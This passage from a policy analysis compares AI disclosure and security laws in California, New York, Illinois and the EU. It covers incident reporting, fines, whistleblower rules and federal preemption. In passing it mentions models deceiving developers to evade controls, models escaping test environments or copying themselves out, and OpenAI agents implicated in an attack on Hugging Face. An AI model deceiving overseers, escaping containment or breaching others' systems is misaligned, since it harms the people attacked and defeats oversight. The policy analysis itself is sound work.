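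Mitch and colleagues also compare ways of writing the rules. Precise rules are easy to check, but companies may do only what is listed and stop thinking about security. Rules that specify only a result, such as keeping intruders away from the weights, work better across different companies but need a skilled inspector to judge whether a plan is good enough. For AI, they suggest combining precise rules for basic controls with more flexible ones for the hardest threats.

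Mitch and colleagues then outline four options. Under the strictest, a government body would require developers of the most powerful models to submit security plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours and let government specialists try to break in. The others are a security standard for companies that sell to the government, an industry-run certificate, and continued self-regulation with more government help. They rate the first option highest for security and compliance, and self-regulation lowest on both, but they also rate the first as the most burdensome for companies and self-regulation as the least.

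These ratings rest on judgement. There was too little public data on breaches to determine which existing scheme gives the best security, so the cases show what gets companies to comply, but not how many attacks compliance stops. The case against relying on self-assessment is still strong, because auditors repeatedly found missing controls.

### What carries over to AI developers

The small number of frontier developers is mostly an advantage. An inspector with a dozen companies to visit can get to know each of them, which the health department's investigators could not do. Each developer also has reason to care about the others' conduct, since a disaster at one could lead to restrictions on all of them.

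The nearest precedent is nuclear power. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body with a much better reputation for controlling its members. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also call on the government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few in number, but they compete fiercely, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has no such regulator to call on. An industry scheme for AI would therefore probably perform more like Responsible Care unless a government provided enforcement.

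The rarity of severe harm is a bigger obstacle. Mines have injuries every year, so investors can see whether safety is improving. But if ten AI developers each had a 2% chance a year of losing their most valuable weights to a thief, the chance of five years without a theft would be about 36%. Halving each developer's risk would raise that chance only to about 61%, so five years without a theft would be weak evidence that security had improved.

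AI disclosure has to rely on more frequent warning signs, as mine-safety disclosure does with citations. Attempted intrusions, failed controls, escapes from test environments and the time staff took to notice them would all be informative. But like surgeons' results, these figures can be made to look better without any real improvement, because a company that monitors its systems badly will record fewer incidents. They are useful only alongside some check on how well the company monitors its systems.

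Developers need to keep the details of their security measures secret, but they could still be graded as restaurants are. Diners see a grade from an inspector who has been in the kitchen, but not the inspector's notes. An independent examiner could likewise inspect a developer's defences in confidence and publish the security level reached, the date and any serious refusal of access. The payment-card scans show that such a grade is only as reliable as the examination behind it, so developers should not be able to shop around for a lenient examiner.

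It is less certain who would act on the grade. Ordinary users would probably ignore it, for the reasons that weaken the 1981 argument. Large business customers, insurers and governments that buy AI services have more at stake and could make a good grade a condition of a contract. Investors may also act on it as developers sell shares to the public. The mining study gives some reason to put security and incident records in the financial reports those investors already read, even if the same facts are available elsewhere. That would cost little, but the effect on mines was modest, and a developer's investors may tolerate a lot of risk if most of the harm would fall on other people.

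## Meeting binding disclosure law

Four laws set out what large AI developers must publish and report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

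The American laws mostly require a company to describe its own safety practices and then follow the description. The European rules also set some standards for the practices themselves.

### Which developers the laws cover

All three states use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a large frontier developer and has many more duties. New York first defined large developers by computing power but later adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

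The European threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the company's revenue, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but to none of the American laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research centre CSIS, finds that the European rules cover a broader range of models, risks and kinds of harm than any state's rules.

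### A large developer's duties in California

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

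The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. A system card can serve as this report. The GPT-6 Astra card doesn't list intended uses, so an assessor should look for them elsewhere on OpenAI's website.

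The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. This may allow more cases like GPT-5.4 Pro, the more powerful version that OpenAI's card did not cover.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The White House commitments did not require this. The summaries are confidential, which protects the companies' plans but means the public must rely on the office to read them.

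Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, this ban also covers statements about how well they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

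### Reporting incidents

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. Stealing the weights of a company's best model counts only if it results in death or injury, and the same condition applies to losing control of a model. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

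It is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is reported to have been hurt, so the law would have required a report only if the behaviour of OpenAI's agents met the test for deception. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to tighten the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

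The EU's code of practice is stricter about stolen weights. It gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

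| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
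| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer covered by all these laws would be wise to plan for the shortest deadline in each row. The first report can be brief, because California and New York both let the company amend it later.

### What New York and Illinois add

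The final RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, copies most of SB 53 but changes some important words. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official therefore has stronger grounds to reject a framework of general statements. In New York, the regulator must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for reports on internal use.

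New York is setting up an office for this work inside its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years identifying their owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the office's costs. These payments give the state a steadier source of money for supervision than a yearly budget. According to Morrison Foerster, the legislature also cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

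Illinois' main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its safety framework, according to the National Law Review. The company publishes a redacted summary, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the full report. The law also has rules on record keeping and auditors' access, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

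Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. CSIS reports that earlier drafts of both states' bills required companies to use outside evaluators, and that legislators removed the requirement before passage. An audit will catch a company that ignores its framework, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

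Lawyers give different start dates for the Illinois duties. The National Law Review puts most of them, including incident reports and whistleblower protections, in January 2028. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, says most provisions start in January 2027 and only the framework and audit duties come later. Until the state clarifies the dates, a developer should be ready to report incidents from January 2027, which it has to do in New York anyway.

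### What the EU requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

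The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model before they put it on the market. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Regulators may therefore learn more about a model under the European rules than under California's, and the public may learn less.

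Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the AI Act. The Commission can't fine Meta for breaking the code, but it will probably use the code to judge what counts as adequate compliance with the Act.

The code's security provisions call for background checks, or an equivalent measure, for employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Someone who handles only marketing data would not need a check, which is consistent with the argument for focusing vetting on the few people with the most dangerous access. The code also recommends training staff to recognise insider threats and running models in isolated environments so that they can't copy themselves out.

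### The laws against the four practices

In this table, "description" means that the company must publish an account of what it does but may choose what to do.

| Practice | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Required | Required | Required | Required, mainly for regulators and business customers |
| Security of weights | Description | Detailed description | Description, with a yearly audit | Required by the Act for models with systemic risk; the code lists measures |
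| Staff vetting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing in lawyers' summaries | Not mentioned in the Act; the code calls for background checks |
| Spending on safety research | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing in lawyers' summaries | Nothing |

A large developer has to do what its framework describes, so the effect on security is greater than the word "description" suggests. If the framework says that two people must approve every copy of the weights, one unapproved copy could cost the developer $1 million. The same copy may not be a violation if the framework says only that the developer uses appropriate access controls.

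None of the laws clearly requires a company to pay for safety research. Under the EU code, signatories should give risk management enough staff, money and computing power, but they could use all of it to test their own products. SB 53 also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academic researchers could use. The state would pay for the cluster, however, and even the planning depends on the legislature funding it.

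### Protection for employees who report problems

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and normally brief directors every quarter.

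These protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice that someone had switched off access logs might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could still help. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

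The law also doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside researchers. It would therefore offer little help to someone in the position of the three OpenAI researchers dismissed in October 2026, if the company dismissed that person for contact with outside safety organisations.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois has stronger rules on internal reporting. CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

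### How a promise becomes enforceable

A safety framework that a company publishes to meet a voluntary commitment can later become legally binding. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when no law required one. Since January 2026, SB 53 has allowed California's attorney general to seek a fine if OpenAI violates the current version. The law also covers the frameworks that companies wrote to fulfil the Seoul commitments, which contain no penalty themselves.

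Consumer-protection law can apply to other promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, including through false claims about safety. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates that order.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In confirming the investigation, the official did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing or say whether the agency was examining their safety promises.

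The White House accord, signed the day before, has no penalties of its own. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that making the commitments public may let the FTC punish companies that break them. That is plausible for factual claims. For example, the FTC would have a straightforward case if a signatory announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls without hiring one.

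It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word. Cato itself asks who would decide whether they were, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The accord also sets no deadline, so a company without an auditor can say it is still looking for one. A federal agency may also be reluctant to sue over an agreement that the president describes as a success.

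### The first year of enforcement

An early dispute under SB 53 was over what OpenAI's framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as a High cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that were not in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and called its own wording ambiguous. If a company can explain afterwards what unclear wording in its framework meant, the attorney general has to prove that it meant something else.

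The state's largest action so far relies on older laws. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

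Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also accuses it of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In the complaint, he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

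Neither of those reports mentions a claim under SB 53, and neither does The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which names the state's Unfair Competition Law. One likely attraction of the older laws is that a court order could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million. The older laws also don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

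OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It cites the technical and independent reports it has published and its stronger safeguards. The state complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's account of the complaint, relayed by The Vanguard USA. No court has tested these claims, but the dispute suggests that published reports don't always give officials what they need to judge a company's conduct.

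Outsiders can't yet tell how well incident reporting works. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due then too. A low number of reported incidents would not prove that companies had few serious failures, because some failures may have fallen outside the narrow definition of an incident.

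*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study led by Scott Singer, is the most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. The study finds that California still has to make basic choices, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also calls for better capacity to evaluate models and for measures to ensure that the government is told enough about serious incidents.

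These conclusions fit the problems that came up in the law's first year. However, one of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI. The study discloses all three moves. They are probably hard to avoid in so small a field, but each of these employers has a stake in how the state applies the law.

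### What the largest fines would cost

OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% |

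The European figure is approximate, because the Commission would use turnover for the previous financial year, which is lower than an annualised rate for a fast-growing company. Even so, California would have to prove 600 violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to reach the same amount. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court may have to decide whether a month without a required safeguard is one violation or 30.

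For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's is at least €15 million, or roughly 3%. The American laws are therefore weakest against the companies with the most computing power.

Suppose a framework requires OpenAI to delay a product that would bring in a tenth of its revenue. Each week of delay would cost about $38 million in sales. A company that looked only at the fine would release the product and pay. In practice it would also face bad publicity, document requests from investigators and perhaps a suit under other laws, but companies already faced those consequences before SB 53.

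### Whether penalties lead to vaguer promises

Since SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. For example, two developers might have identical defences, but one writes that nobody can copy its weights without two approvals, while the other writes that it limits access as appropriate. The first has given the public more useful information, but it is also the only one likely to face a fine if a manager copies the weights without a second person's approval.

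The changes to companies' frameworks give this worry limited support. Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened their promises to pause in February and April 2025, months before California enacted SB 53 that September, so the law's penalties can't have been the main cause. In February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause. But it gave competition as its reason, and its policy had contained an exception for competitors' conduct since before the law took effect.

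Some evidence also points in the other direction, since the Future of Life Institute linked companies' fuller frameworks to legal deadlines. The law may therefore have made frameworks longer while giving companies another reason to avoid firm promises in them. Counting pages or subjects would show only the first effect.

A better test would compare each company's framework from September 2025 with its version a year later, subject by subject. Researchers would count the commitments whose breach an outsider could detect, such as those with a number, a deadline or a named person's approval. If these became rarer only on the subjects where a breach was most likely, fear of penalties would be a good explanation. California's requirement that companies publicly justify each material change will help by creating a dated record of their reasons.

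Legislators can also reduce the incentive directly by requiring detail, as New York does, or by listing security measures, as the EU code does. California could set a minimum for basic controls, such as two-person approval, and let companies design the rest.

### Arguments for binding and voluntary rules

One argument for binding rules is that they reach companies that would not disclose voluntarily. A statute covers every developer above its threshold, including those founded later, and stays in force after public attention fades. It also keeps careful companies from losing business to competitors that skip disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a research organisation that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

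Other critics think SB 53 asks for too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law leads developers to disclose what they intend to do, when catastrophic risk calls for verifying that they comply. The first year supports this criticism, because much of what the public learned about OpenAI's failures came from the company that was attacked, OpenAI's own reports and outside investigators.

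Cato argues for the voluntary approach. Under the accord, companies can change their controls as models change, and can choose a technically skilled auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An auditor may also find a weakness before it causes harm. If an accident happens, the audit records could help a court tell recklessness from a gap in the best practice of the time.

But Cato also concedes that the accord does not bind new companies, gives smaller ones no say and puts no clear limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short. Cato worries that officials could use this discretion to punish companies they dislike. That is a strong objection to relying on the accord, and a statute would largely answer it. SB 53, for example, specifies who can sue, for what and for how much.

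Trade secrets are a harder problem for binding rules. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less exposed to this complaint because it allows redactions and keeps the most sensitive reports confidential, but this means the public has to trust officials to read those reports carefully.

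Companies also object to following several similar laws at once. Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. The burden so far looks manageable for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, since the three states share their definitions and most of their requirements. California and New York can also accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict.

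### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers since 2025. That year, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but dropped it. Its leaders then considered adding a similar provision to a defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general opposed the provision. The Federal Communications Commission also opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

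In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace state laws. Illinois passed its own law a few months later with bipartisan support.

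Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of software flaws, led the administration to partly change its approach. It considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release, but the executive order it issued in June 2026 only created a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access. According to CSIS, the government also used export controls on 12 June to block non-citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A company can therefore face sudden and severe federal restrictions even though no general federal law sets out its safety duties.

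The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 by a Republican and a Democrat, would replace differing state rules with a national standard. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of critical incidents within 24 hours. On those points it is at least as strict as the state laws, so overriding them would not necessarily weaken disclosure. The effect would depend on the final wording, the penalties and whether states could still enforce their own consumer-protection laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced at the same time, would go beyond disclosure by letting the Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed or stopped.

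California has kept adding to its AI rules. By early October Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards and an order calling for research into how to shut down rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation to close what it called a federal oversight "gap". Varona (2026) reports that the recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. If legislators adopt the standards, California would begin judging whether a developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows the ones it chose.
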